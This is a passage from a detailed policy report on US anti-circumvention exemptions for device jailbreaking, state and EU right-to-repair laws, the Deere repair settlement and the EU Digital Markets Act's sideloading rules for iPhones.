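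By 2015 petitioners were asking for separate exemptions for mobile devices, consoles and televisions. Tablets succeeded this time, because the Register now had a workable definition that left out laptops and e-book readers. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Win for Software Freedom on TVs* (2015) announced that the group had also won an exemption for smart televisions, six years before it sued Vizio. The list has kept growing since then, but consoles have never joined it:

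| Year | Devices added to the jailbreaking exemptions | Main refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Phones | – |
| 2012 | None | Tablets, games consoles |
| 2015 | Tablets and other general mobile devices, smart televisions | Games consoles, dedicated e-book readers |
| 2018 | Voice assistants, such as smart speakers | – |
| 2021 | Video streaming boxes and sticks, routers and other network devices | – |

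Jailbreaking exemptions took eleven years to extend from phones to routers, although supporters made nearly the same legal argument each time. They argued that owners make fair use of a device's software when they change it to run another lawful program. The delay came mostly from the rule that an exemption must describe a particular class of works, which requires supporters to define each type of device and produce evidence that people want to jailbreak it.

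### The unlocking episode

Phone networks in the US often sold phones that worked only with their own service. Removing that restriction, known as unlocking, also means getting past a digital lock. Exemptions in 2006 and 2010 allowed it, but in October 2012 the Librarian limited the exemption to phones bought before 26 January 2013. The Register had found that customers could buy unlocked phones and that networks would unlock many others on request. She was also less sure than before that people who bought a phone owned the copy of the software on it, because a recent court ruling had treated some software buyers as licensees rather than owners.

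Sina Khanifar, who had once received a legal threat from Motorola over his phone-unlocking business, started a petition on the White House website to make unlocking legal. More than 114,000 people signed, enough to require an official reply. In March 2013 the White House agreed that people should be able to unlock their phones without risking penalties. Congress then passed the Unlocking Consumer Choice and Wireless Competition Act, which President Obama signed on 1 August 2014. It restored the 2010 exemption and let owners have someone else unlock their phones.

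The Act did not make the exemption permanent, so the Librarian had to consider it again in 2015. Representative Zoe Lofgren had proposed a much broader bill, which would have legalised circumvention for noninfringing purposes and the tools for it, but Congress never passed it. Congress did reverse an unpopular decision in less than two years, which is encouraging for device owners in one respect. But legislators chose the narrowest fix available even though almost everyone had a phone and the networks had little public sympathy, so owners of a less common device could hardly count on the same response.

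### What the current exemptions cover

The exemption for phones and tablets allows circumvention "for the sole purpose of enabling interoperability" between the device's software and lawfully obtained apps. It also lets owners remove unwanted software. The exemptions for televisions, voice assistants and network devices do not apply if the owner is trying to gain unauthorised access to other copyrighted works, such as films on a streaming service.

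None of the jailbreaking exemptions covers ordinary PCs or graphics cards. The phone exemption extends to a "portable all-purpose mobile computing device", which must have an operating system "primarily designed for mobile use" and be something a person carries or wears. A desktop computer fails both conditions, and a laptop with Windows or Linux fails at least the first. A graphics card is a component, unlike anything on the list. PCs are probably missing because their owners have rarely needed to jailbreak anything, so nobody has had to collect evidence for an exemption. If PC makers removed the option to turn off Secure Boot, owners could petition for one, but they might have to wait up to three years for the next round to begin.

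Other exemptions cover PCs for narrower purposes. People may break locks on lawfully acquired devices for good-faith security research, and on most consumer devices for diagnosis, maintenance or repair. But the rules define repair as restoring a device to its original specifications, so removing a limit the maker built in would not qualify. An exemption from 2021 helps copyleft enforcers by letting people with legal standing inspect a device for free software that its maker may be using in breach of the licence.

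### The refusal for AI research

In the 2024 round, petitioners asked for an exemption to study generative AI models. Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Starts Rulemaking on New AI, Repair Exemptions* (2023) described it as a way for researchers to examine the models for possible bias. Security researchers already had an exemption, but they worried that it did not cover this work because bias is not a security flaw in the usual sense.

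The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) recommended refusing the request, and the Librarian refused it. The researchers mostly used ordinary accounts to reach models running on AI companies' servers. They feared that a company would suspend an account for breaking its terms of service, or limit how many questions they could ask. An exemption from section 1201 would not have prevented either, so the Register concluded that the petitioners had not shown that the ban was causing the harm. She also doubted that many of their techniques, such as writing prompts to get around a model's safeguards, counted as circumvention. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported the Office's view that the problem lay outside the scope of section 1201.

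NTIA (2024) had advised the Librarian to grant an exemption for what it called "AI trustworthiness research". It saw this work as a natural extension of security research and thought legal uncertainty was deterring researchers. The Register seems right that an exemption cannot reopen a suspended account. NTIA's concern still has some merit, because a company could threaten to sue a critic under section 1201 to discourage them, even if it would probably lose. The exemptions are designed for people who have a copy of the software and are much less useful when it runs on someone else's server.

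Academics who build AI models have done better under the ban than those who test them. Researchers at non-profit institutions may break locks on films and e-books to analyse large collections by computer. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) quotes the Office as confirming in October 2026 that this covers compiling training data for AI models. IPWatchdog explains that an institution may let outside researchers use a collection on its servers but may not give them copies.

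### The free speech challenge

EFF has long argued that nobody should need the Librarian's permission for a lawful use. In 2016 it filed Green v. Department of Justice on behalf of Matthew Green, a computer science professor who studies security, and Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an inventor who wanted to sell a device for editing protected video. They claimed that section 1201 violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

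People often need to get past a lock to quote a film in a review or publish research on a flaw. EFF argued that the ban stopped so much of this that it was too broad to be valid. Green and Huang also argued that the exemption procedure was a prior restraint, a system in which people need official approval before they may speak. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the plaintiffs twice. In December 2022 it upheld a lower court's refusal to suspend the law while the case continued (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Matthew Green v. DOJ*, 2022). In August 2024 it rejected the challenge to the law as a whole. According to Mondaq's *DC Circuit Rejects First Amendment Challenge to the DMCA*, the court held that section 1201 regulates conduct rather than speech. The Association of American Publishers,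 which supported the government in the case, highlights the court's comparison with trespass law, under which a ban on breaking into a building is valid even though some burglars might want to read the books inside. The court also held that the exemption procedure is not a prior restraint.

The comparison with trespass suits a streaming service better than a phone, because someone who jailbreaks a phone may be changing only her own property. But the constitutional question was whether the law restricts speech, and most jailbreaking is not speech. The ruling leaves open whether someone could defeat the law in a case where it blocked a particular publication. Still, the First Amendment no longer looks like a general route to legal jailbreaking in the court that hears most challenges to federal agencies.

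### Medical devices and the 2027 round

An exemption for repairing medical devices has survived in court but is still at risk. The Librarian adopted it in 2021 to let people get past the devices' locks for diagnosis, maintenance and repair. It mainly helps hospitals and independent repair companies, which compete with the manufacturers' own technicians. Manufacturers warned that it would endanger patients, but the Food and Drug Administration told the Copyright Office that it did not share this view, according to Robert Kerwin, the lawyer for a repair trade group.

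Two trade associations for device makers, the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance and AdvaMed, sued the Library of Congress in February 2022. A district court dismissed the case because it found the Library immune from such claims. In June 2024, the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress*. It held that courts can review exemptions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows them to strike down arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. The ruling gave companies a new way to challenge exemptions and presumably gave petitioners a way to challenge refusals.

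On 1 September 2026 the same court upheld the exemption. The opinion, in Law.co's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026), goes through the four main questions about fair use. The court accepted that repairers use the software for a new purpose, to restore a broken machine, and that the software is functional rather than artistic. They copy no more than the repair needs. They may take repair business from the makers, but the court did not count this as harm to the market for the software, because nobody was selling copies of it. However, the judges were deciding whether the Librarian had acted reasonably, not whether any particular repair was fair use, so another court could reach a different answer in an infringement case.

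The makers mainly argued that they license repair software separately from the software that runs the machine. If so, an independent technician who uses the repair software is using it for its intended purpose, and the maker loses a sale. The court answered that the makers had never given the Copyright Office evidence of this distinction.

Comments on renewing exemptions were due on 28 September, less than four weeks after the ruling. Gayed, whose investment newsletter quotes at length from the Office's notice of 28 October, reports that AdvaMed submitted sworn statements in which device executives described separate repair software protected by its own locks. Philips and trade groups for the film, music and games industries also opposed renewal. The Office decided that the new evidence might make its earlier record unreliable, so supporters of the exemption will have to prove their case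 again. The current exemption stays in force until October 2027.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) states that the Office reviewed 43 renewal petitions and that the Register intends to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions from October 2027 to October 2030. These include the jailbreaking exemptions and the exemption for vehicle repair, which raised concerns from carmakers. Weinberg's *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)* reports that nobody opposed his petition to renew an exemption that lets owners of 3D printers use other companies' printing materials.

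The Office received 25 petitions for new or broader exemptions and sorted them, along with medical repair, into ten classes. The classes include captioning, disc playback, two on video games, and a broad one on repair with a separate part for medical devices. Another covers jailbreaking smart televisions to remove automatic content recognition, software that identifies what is on the screen and can report it to the maker or to advertisers. The existing television exemption lets owners add apps but, unlike the one for phones, does not mention removing software. Supporters must file evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027. Replies are due on 22 March, and hearings follow in the spring.

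### Permission without tools

An exemption lifts the ban on breaking a lock but not the bans on supplying the means to do it. The final rule in the Federal Register, *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021), states this limit explicitly, and the Librarian has no power to change it. Under the statute, an exemption is also no defence to a claim under the supply bans. So a person can legally jailbreak an iPhone, but a programmer who gives that person a jailbreaking program may be breaking the law.

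Very few owners could jailbreak a modern phone without help, because it requires finding an unknown flaw in software that a large company has spent years securing, and then writing a program to exploit it. Volunteers have published iPhone jailbreaks for most of the phone's history, and Apple has usually responded by fixing the flaws instead of suing. The volunteers can argue that the permanent exception for reverse engineering protects them, but courts have not settled whether it does.

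Companies sometimes sue under the tool bans. In 2019 Apple sued Corellium, which sold virtual copies of iPhones to security researchers, and later added a claim that Corellium was supplying circumvention tools. They settled that claim in 2021. Gary Bowser, a Canadian member of a group that sold devices for running pirated games on the Nintendo Switch and other consoles, pleaded guilty to supplying circumvention devices and was sentenced in 2022 to 40 months in prison. His group was profiting from piracy, which is very different from offering a free tool for adding apps to a phone. But the tool bans contain no general exception for supplying a tool to people with a lawful purpose.

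Repair shops face the same problem. Several exemptions no longer require the owner to do the work personally, so a technician may be able to break the lock for a customer. But the tool bans also cover services, so a shop that advertises this work takes a legal risk. In a 2017 policy study, the Copyright Office asked Congress for the power to approve such help. It also suggested making some exemptions permanent, including those for unlocking and repair. Congress has not adopted either proposal.

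Temporary exemptions also discourage investment. A company that built a repair business or an alternative operating system around an exemption could lose its legal basis at the next review, as phone unlockers did in 2012. Routine renewals have made this less likely, but medical repairers now face the same uncertainty after relying on their exemption for five years.

Much depends on who runs the exemption procedure. President Trump dismissed the Librarian, Carla Hayden, in May 2025 and named Todd Blanche, then the Justice Department's second most senior official, as acting Librarian. Blanche was still the named defendant when the D.C. Circuit ruled on medical devices. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to reorganise several agencies. *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* (Mullin, 2026), written for EFF, criticised the bill as a fundamental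 change to the Copyright Office. An administration that wanted to keep a certain kind of lock, including one meant to restrict AI computing, could try to have the Librarian refuse an exemption for it. Under the 2024 ruling, the Librarian would have to defend such a refusal in court, but the lock would remain protected during the case.

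## Right-to-repair laws

An exemption from section 1201 lets owners break a lock but does not require anyone to help them. A typical right-to-repair law requires the manufacturer to offer parts, tools, manuals and diagnostic software on fair terms.

Manufacturers usually have to supply only what authorised repairers receive. In Texas, for example, a company that does all its repairs in-house can keep its parts and tools to itself, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Texas repair law expands access to electronics parts and tools*. Most laws also protect trade secrets and exempt whole industries, such as medical devices and games consoles. According to The Colorado Sun, Colorado's exceptions cover source code and anything that would "disable or override any privacy or anti-theft security measures".

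### From cars to electronics

American repair laws began with cars. In 2012 Massachusetts passed a law requiring carmakers to sell independent garages the same diagnostic tools and information as dealers. Carmakers did not want a different rule in every state, so in 2014 they agreed to similar terms nationwide. Newer cars then began sending diagnostic data to their makers over mobile networks, and in 2020 Massachusetts voters extended the law to that data.

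The carmakers sued over the state's rule. In June 2023 the federal road safety agency told them that safety law overrode the rule, because a hacker might use open remote access to interfere with steering or brakes. Two months later the agency accepted a version that works only at short range, and in February 2025 a federal judge rejected the carmakers' challenge.

Right-to-repair laws for electronics came a decade after the first one for cars. New York's governor signed one in December 2022, but only after legislators agreed to exclude equipment sold to businesses and governments and to let manufacturers supply larger assemblies in place of some individual parts. Arnold & Porter's *John Deere's $99 Million Settlement and the Right to Repair Landscape* (2026) lists six states with electronics laws in force by January 2026. Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026), written for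 repair shops, adds Connecticut, Texas and Kansas.

| State | In force | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| New York | December 2023 | Excludes equipment sold to businesses and governments |
| Minnesota | July 2024 | Excludes farm machines and games consoles |
| California | July 2024 | Makers of products costing $100 or more must supply parts for seven years after production ends |
| Oregon | January 2025 | Limits parts pairing |
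| Colorado | January 2026 | Covers business equipment and limits parts pairing |
| Washington | January 2026 | Limits parts pairing |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Unauthorised shops must tell customers if they use used or other companies' parts |
| Texas | September 2026 | Makers may require remote authorisation for parts and tools |
| Kansas | Equipment made for sale from July 2027 | Only the attorney general can enforce it |

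The Texas law applies only to equipment with a wholesale price of at least $50 that is first sold in the state on or after 1 September 2026. Makers have a year from that first sale to supply what repairers need, so the law will take time to have any effect. They may instead offer the original buyer a refund or a replacement. They may also require an internet connection or remote authorisation before a part or tool works, so they can refuse a repair even after selling the part.

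More states may follow. Legislators in 22 states introduced over 50 repair bills in 2026, according to figures from the advocacy group U.S. PIRG in Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026). The bills included one on farm equipment in Iowa and one on wheelchairs in Florida.

### Oregon's limits on parts pairing

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1596* (2024) restricts a form of device lockdown directly. It defines parts pairing as a manufacturer's practice of using software to identify components through a unique identifier. Makers may go on identifying components, but the law forbids them to use the practice in three ways:

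- to prevent or inhibit an owner or independent shop from installing a working part or enabling its functions, even if the maker has not approved the part
- to reduce the device's functionality or performance
- to make the device show misleading warnings about unidentified parts that the owner cannot immediately dismiss.

A manufacturer would probably violate the ban if its phone accepted another company's screen but then switched off automatic brightness. A truthful message that the screen came from another company would probably be allowed. The ban applies to equipment first made, and first sold or used in Oregon, after 1 January 2025.

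Unlike Texas, Oregon also covers companies that have no authorised repairers but repair their own products. Such a company counts as its own authorised repairer, so it must share what it uses. It must provide tools, including software that pairs a new part, free of charge, except for the cost of preparing and shipping physical tools. Independent shops need a recognised certificate of competence to benefit, but owners do not.

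The law has many exceptions. Makers may use parts pairing to limit a battery after a "thermal event" (dangerous overheating). They do not have to supply tools that would override anti-theft or privacy measures an owner has set, unless that owner agrees. None of the section applies to cars, farm machines, medical devices, games consoles, solar power systems, electric toothbrushes or any product never sold at retail to consumers. A new product is also exempt until a year after its manufacture and first sale in the state.

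Apple opposed the bill, Google supported it, and Microsoft and Amazon stayed neutral. Salem Reporter's *‘Right to repair’ bill passes Legislature, heads to Gov. Kotek* quotes John Perry, a senior security manager at Apple, who told a Senate hearing that the wording on parts pairing would undermine "security, safety and privacy". Apple did not want to be required to accept parts of unknown origin. Its concern is most persuasive for fingerprint and face sensors, because a malicious sensor might help someone get into the phone. The law makes no exception for these sensors. The concern is much weaker for screens and cameras, where the maker could tell the owner about an unknown part and let the owner decide.

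Parts that may be stolen are a harder case. Apple refuses to calibrate parts from phones with Activation Lock switched on. Oregon's anti-theft exception excuses makers from supplying certain tools, but it does not mention the separate ban on blocking a working part. Apple could argue that calibrating such a part would override the lock its previous owner set. A repairer could answer that the part works and the phone is rejecting it because of its identifier. No court seems to have decided the question.

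### John Deere's repair software

Deere & Company, the largest US maker of big tractors and combine harvesters, puts software locks on machines that owners could once fix with a wrench. Electronic control units, small computers spread around the machine, run the engine and many other functions. After replacing one, a mechanic needs software to program it before the machine will work properly.

Paul Weiss' *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere* describes two versions of Deere's Service ADVISOR software. Dealers had the full version. Farmers and independent mechanics could buy only a reduced one, which could not reprogram control units, gave incomplete diagnostics and had no access to Deere's database of known faults and fixes. A farmer whose tractor broke down at harvest might therefore have the right part and still have to wait for a dealer. Some farmers used hacked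 software instead.

In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, and the states of Illinois and Minnesota sued Deere. Three more states joined in February. They alleged that Deere had illegally monopolised repairs that need its full software, and cited internal documents in which the company treated its restrictions as a way to sell more parts. Deere answered that its dealers carried out the repairs, not Deere itself. In June 2025 Judge Iain Johnston refused to end the case on that ground, because Deere controlled who could get the software and profited from the parts.

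The parties announced a settlement on 8 July 2026. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had voted against filing the suit because he thought it disrupted settlement talks that could have helped farmers sooner. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) requires Deere, for ten years, to offer owners and independent repairers repair resources equivalent to those it gives dealers, and to release future tools to them once more than half of its US dealer locations have access. An appendix lists 27 functions, including reprogramming control units and disabling electronic locks to allow a repair. Deere has until 31 December 2026 to supply some of them, such as repair software that works offline. Whether a price is fair depends on seven factors, including what dealers pay and what owners can afford.

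The FTC notes that such an order has the force of law only once the judge signs it, but Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. The company did not admit breaking the law.

Repair advocates disagree about how much the order will change. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* calls it a major win, unlike Deere's earlier voluntary promises, which had little or no enforcement. Willie Cade, a longtime campaigner, told the outlet that it gave farmers "real hope". A month later, in WMPL's *Deere settlement is a win for the Right to Repair* (2026), he said the order had so many loopholes that Deere could easily get around it. He doubted that the appendix listed everything dealers can do and wanted an outside body to check the software.

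WMPL's report also criticises the order for not making clear how anyone will monitor compliance. That seems too harsh, since Deere must report every 60 days until it has released everything, and annually for ten years. Officials can inspect Deere's records at five days' notice, and the judge can hold the company in contempt. Cade's worry about completeness is harder to dismiss, because the officials will rely heavily on what Deere tells them.

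Under the FTC order in this settlement, Deere pays only $1 million, towards the states' costs. The $99 million payment that WMPL attributes to the settlement comes from a separate class action by farmers. After legal fees, about $79 million of that would remain for more than 200,000 farmers, or roughly $395 each. *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an estimate that the fund would recover 26% to 53% of the overcharges, compared with a typical 5% to 15%, so the small payments alone do not show that the farmers' lawyers did badly.

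Advocates at first thought the class settlement gave much weaker repair rights than the FTC order, but in July the farmers' lawyers and Deere agreed to interpret the repair resources in both deals the same way. The final fairness hearing is set for 19 January 2027, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026).

Neither settlement covers Deere's construction and forestry machines. Farm Policy News reported that a Chicago landscaping company sued over those in May 2026. Deere's new farm software, PRO Service, had only about a thousand daily users a year after its launch, and Deere was struggling to make customers aware of it, according to a September 2026 WIRED article that Tsai quotes.

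### The EU Repair Directive

The EU's repair law, Directive 2024/1799, requires manufacturers to carry out repairs as well as to help others do so. Governments had to apply it from 31 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Directive on repair of goods*, makers of listed products must repair them within a reasonable time and for a reasonable price, even after the legal guarantee has run out. They must also charge reasonable prices for any spare parts they provide. For all consumer goods, consumers who choose repair over replacement under the guarantee get an extra year of cover.

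The directive's most important rule on device lockdown forbids makers of the listed products from using contract terms, hardware or software to impede repair, unless "legitimate and objective factors" justify it. The directive lists the protection of intellectual property as one such factor but does not give a complete list. It also specifically protects independent repairers who use second-hand, compatible or 3D-printed parts that meet legal requirements for safety and intellectual property.

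Oregon's law bans specific results and lists exceptions, so a manufacturer can usually tell whether its design complies. The EU rule covers more techniques but leaves courts to decide which reasons for using them are good enough. For example, Apple could defend a paired fingerprint sensor on security grounds in the EU, but in Oregon it would need an exception that applies.

Right to Repair Europe (2026), a campaign coalition, lists phones, tablets, washing machines, dishwashers, refrigerators, tumble dryers, electronic displays, welding equipment, servers and data storage products among the products covered. Coverage expanded to space heaters in July 2026 and will expand to batteries for e-bikes and e-scooters in February 2027. Vacuum cleaners appear in the directive's annex, but the regulation the annex refers to contains no repair requirements for them. The coalition's list does not include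 laptops or desktop PCs.

A directive generally gives consumers rights against companies only after their country has passed its own law. On 30 July, the day before the deadline, only "a handful" of the 27 member states had told the Commission they had finished, according to Right to Repair Europe. Others had published drafts or were well advanced, but many were behind.

### The enforcement record

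On 28 August 2026 the technology writer Karl Bode reported in Techdirt that he had yet to see a state enforce any part of a new repair law, despite "no shortage of corporate offenders". Attorneys general could have sent private warnings without his knowing, but he would be less likely to miss a public lawsuit, because companies and campaigners follow these laws closely.

The laws are recent, which explains part of the record. New York's electronics law had been in force for less than three years, those in Colorado and Washington for eight months, and the one in Texas had not yet taken effect, though Bode describes some of the laws as approaching four or five years old.

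How some states wrote their laws may explain more of it. According to the Tech Care Association, only the attorney general can enforce the law in Texas, Connecticut and Kansas. Texas must also first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. Oregon's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each day of a violation, but only after a consumer complains. If the attorney general's office is busy with larger cases, a shop that cannot get a part has nobody else to turn to.

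Colorado treats a breach of its right-to-repair law as a deceptive trade practice, which lets injured businesses sue. In August 2026 Acme Revival, which connects customers with repair technicians, sued three manufacturers there. Bode (2026), in *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law*, identifies them as Toast, which makes restaurant payment terminals; Owl Labs, which makes meeting cameras; and Blackmagic Design, which makes professional camera equipment. Acme alleges that Toast failed or refused to supply what it needed to fix faults such as dead batteries and broken card readers. The allegations remain unproven, but the suits may give judges their first chance to decide what such a law requires.

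Some companies may comply without a lawsuit. The Tech Care Association found that Apple had listed parts for its new Mac mini and Google had posted manuals for its latest phones. The laws are probably not the only reason, since Apple opened its self-service repair programme in 2022, before any state's electronics law was in force. The association advises shops to check what they can order before promising a repair, because a law doesn't guarantee that a part is available.

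### Security and safety

In *Nixing the Fix*, a May 2021 report to Congress, the FTC found "scant evidence" for manufacturers' justifications for repair restrictions. It examined their arguments that wider access to repair tools would help thieves and hackers, that untrained people could injure themselves with lithium batteries, and that unfamiliar technicians might misuse customers' data. The FTC accepted that damaged batteries can catch fire, but found that manufacturers had not shown that independent repairs caused more injuries than authorised ones. It also found no evidence that independent shops were more likely to misuse data.

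The FTC's conclusions put the burden of proof on manufacturers, which seems fair when they want to stop people from repairing their own property. But a lack of evidence is less reassuring about tools that few outsiders had been allowed to use. The FTC also said little about equipment that a foreign government might attack.

In 2022, researchers at the University of Guelph in Canada took laptops to 16 repair providers and found that technicians at six of them had looked through customers' personal data. The privacy risk is real, but parts pairing would not have helped, because a technician with the customer's password can read the files whichever screen is fitted. Oregon addresses the problem more directly by requiring repairers, including authorised ones, to tell customers how to protect their data. The Massachusetts dispute suggests that a sound security objection does not always justify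 a ban, since a short-range connection gave garages the data without exposing cars to attack over the internet.

### Data centres and critical infrastructure

Most state laws do not cover the machines that train the largest AI models. Oregon's law covers products that people generally use for personal, family or household purposes, and New York's excludes business sales. Both would exclude an AI chip that its maker sells only to data centres. Oregon's law probably covers a graphics card for a home PC. Its exception for games consoles includes their components but does not extend to general-purpose PCs that can also run games.

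Colorado's law covers more equipment. The Colorado General Assembly's *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair* (2026) describes the existing right as covering "all digital electronic equipment", which on its face includes servers and AI chips.

That document summarises a bill, SB26-090, that would have narrowed the law. It would have exempted information technology equipment "intended for use" in critical infrastructure, a term federal law uses for systems so vital that their loss would seriously harm the country. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents manufacturers, strongly supported the bill, as did IBM and the network equipment maker Cisco.

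Opponents objected mainly to the definition. iFixit, which sells repair tools and parts, pointed out in *A New Colorado Bill Could Blow a Hole* that the bill named no particular products. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer group, also thought the federal definition was too broad. Power plants and police forces buy the same laptops and routers as everyone else, so a manufacturer could have claimed that almost any model was meant for them.

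The bill passed its first Senate hearing unanimously on 2 April and the full Senate on 16 April. Techdirt's *Tech Companies Fail To Kill Colorado’s ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026) reports that it later failed, after press coverage drew attention to it. A narrower bill that listed, say, control systems for power stations would have been easier to defend, and supporters of the failed bill may well propose one.

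The EU directive lists servers, but it covers goods that consumers buy, so it does little for data-centre operators. A separate 2019 EU regulation applies to servers sold to businesses. It requires manufacturers to make components such as processors and graphics cards removable for repair and to keep firmware updates available for years.

### Repair and modification

None of these laws gives owners a general right to change what a device will run. Oregon defines a repair tool partly by its use in restoring a product "to a fully functional condition". Owners there can insist that a phone accept another company's screen, but nothing in the law requires the phone's maker to unlock the bootloader or allow another operating system.

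The Deere order makes the same distinction, entitling owners to whatever they need to keep a machine working "in accordance with factory specifications". They can disable a lock to make a repair and reinstall the software Deere supplies, but Deere does not have to help them write their own software or remove a limit it built in. The US copyright exemptions for repair use a similar standard.

If manufacturers built a limit on AI computing into a chip's firmware, the limit would be part of the factory specifications. A repairer could then demand the means to restore the chip with its limit, but not the means to remove the limit. Parts-pairing laws could interfere if a home PC used component identifiers to reject replacement graphics cards that lacked the limit. The PC's maker might then be breaking Oregon's law, unless a federal law overrode it.

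## The EU Digital Markets Act: sideloading and interoperability

Repair laws mostly help owners restore the software and parts a device came with. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) helps some owners add software that the maker doesn't offer. Since March 2024, it has required Apple to let iPhone users in the EU install apps from outside the App Store. But Apple still reviews and signs each of these apps, and it has spent more than two years arguing with regulators over what else it may control.

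### Who counts as a gatekeeper

The Act binds only gatekeepers, which are very large platform companies that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Apple’s actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper* (2026), these companies provide "core platform services", without which businesses can hardly reach people online. A company normally qualifies if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

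Each designation names particular services, and the duties apply only to those. Apple's covers the App Store, the Safari browser, the iPhone's operating system iOS and, since April 2024, the iPad's operating system, but not the Mac's. Microsoft's covers Windows. PC owners can already install almost any Windows program, and the Act would stop Microsoft from ending that in the EU, for example by allowing apps only from its own store. No console maker is a gatekeeper for its console, so the Act doesn't require Nintendo to open the Switch.

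Under ordinary competition law, an authority has to define a market in each case, prove that a company abused its power there and defend the decision in court, which can take a decade. The DMA sets duties in advance, and the Commission needs to show only that a gatekeeper broke one. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes the Act's aim as "contestable and fair markets", in which rivals have a real chance to win customers from the largest platforms. Gatekeepers therefore owe most of these duties to other businesses, and device owners benefit mainly from what those businesses can offer them as a result.

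### What Article 6(4) requires

Article 6(4) covers apps and app stores. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100206* (2024), the decision that opened an investigation of Apple, closely restates the rule. A gatekeeper must "allow and technically enable the installation and effective use" of other companies' apps and app stores on its operating system, and it must let people get them without using its own store.

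The duty to enable installation goes further than a US jailbreaking exemption, because Apple itself had to make iOS accept apps from outside the App Store. The word "effective" also matters, because without it a gatekeeper could offer a route that costs too much or takes too many steps for anyone to use.

The rule has two exceptions, besides a general power to exempt gatekeepers on grounds of public health or public security. A gatekeeper may act to stop outside apps and stores from endangering "the integrity of the hardware or operating system". It may also offer settings that let users protect their security, provided that these are not the default. In both cases the gatekeeper must show that its measures are "strictly necessary and proportionate". Apple could presumably offer an optional iPhone mode that blocks all outside apps, but it could not sell phones with that mode already on. Article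 13 also bars gatekeepers from undermining these duties by other means, such as contract terms or a confusing interface.

Article 6(4) covers only apps that run on the gatekeeper's own operating system. It contains no provision on unlocking a bootloader or installing a different operating system, so it does not help an owner who wants to replace iOS.

### Apple's review of outside apps

Every app for an iPhone or iPad in the EU has to pass a review that Apple calls notarization, whichever store or website it comes from. Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* describes automated checks and human review for malware, serious bugs, misleading descriptions and collection of private data without the user's knowledge. Apple then encrypts and signs the app, and the device checks during installation that nobody has altered it and that it came through an authorised store or website. If Apple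 later decides that an installed app contains known malware, it can stop the app from launching.

Apple is therefore still the only signer of iPhone software in the EU, as it is elsewhere. Owners can choose among more app stores, but they cannot authorize another signer. The notarization rules forbid apps to download executable code, which rules out sideloaded apps designed to fetch and run other programs. The signing requirement also limits what free software can offer. A developer can publish an app's source code in a rival store, but an owner who changes the code needs a new signature from Apple's system. People can sign an app for their own phone with a free Apple developer account, but that signature expires after seven days.

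Notarization is narrower than the App Store's review because it leaves out Apple's rules on content and business models. In February 2025, AltStore PAL, a rival store, began offering Hot Tub, a pornography app of a kind Apple bans from its own store. The app had passed notarization, but Apple said it was deeply concerned and that the Act had forced it to allow the app.

Whether the Act permits compulsory notarization remains an open question. When the Commission opened its sideloading case in June 2024, it left the review system out but reserved the right to investigate it later. Apple's best argument for the requirement is that an app from a developer's own site has no store operator behind it, so a criminal could harm users for a long time before anyone noticed (Apple, 2026). But Apple accepts a looser system on the Mac, where notarization is automated and owners can use the settings to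 open an app that hasn't been notarized. Notarization with a similar override on the iPhone would still protect people who leave the settings alone, so it is hard to see why a review with no override is "strictly necessary".

### Conditions for stores and warning screens

At first, Apple allowed very few companies to run a rival store. An operator needed a legal presence in the EU and either a €1 million letter of credit from a bank, or two years in Apple's developer programme and an app with over a million EU installs in the previous year. To offer apps on its own website, a developer needed both the two years and the million installs. Only companies that had already succeeded in Apple's store could distribute apps this way, so the option was useless to a developer whose app Apple had rejected.

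The conditions in force since 1 October 2026 are much easier to meet. A company no longer needs a base in the EU and has to pass only one of several tests. These include being listed on a stock market, having funding from an established venture capital firm, being audited by a licensed accountant, or being a school, government body or approved non-profit. A small firm can qualify by paying for an audit, but a hobbyist will usually still have to use someone else's store.

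Users also faced obstacles. To install a rival store in 2024, they had to start the download from a website, approve the developer in the phone's settings, and then confirm the installation. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite* and runs a rival store, said that about 65% of the people who began this process gave up. In 2025 it reported that the figure had fallen to about 25% after Apple simplified the steps. Epic has fought Apple in court for years and is not a neutral source, but its figures compare the same store before and after the change. The drop suggests that the steps themselves, and not only lack of interest, had kept many people out.

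Apple plans further changes in iOS 27.2, including a new installation screen. EU users will also be able to install apps from outside the App Store for up to 90 days while travelling outside the EU. Otherwise, they can do so only within the EU.

### Working out the Core Technology Fee

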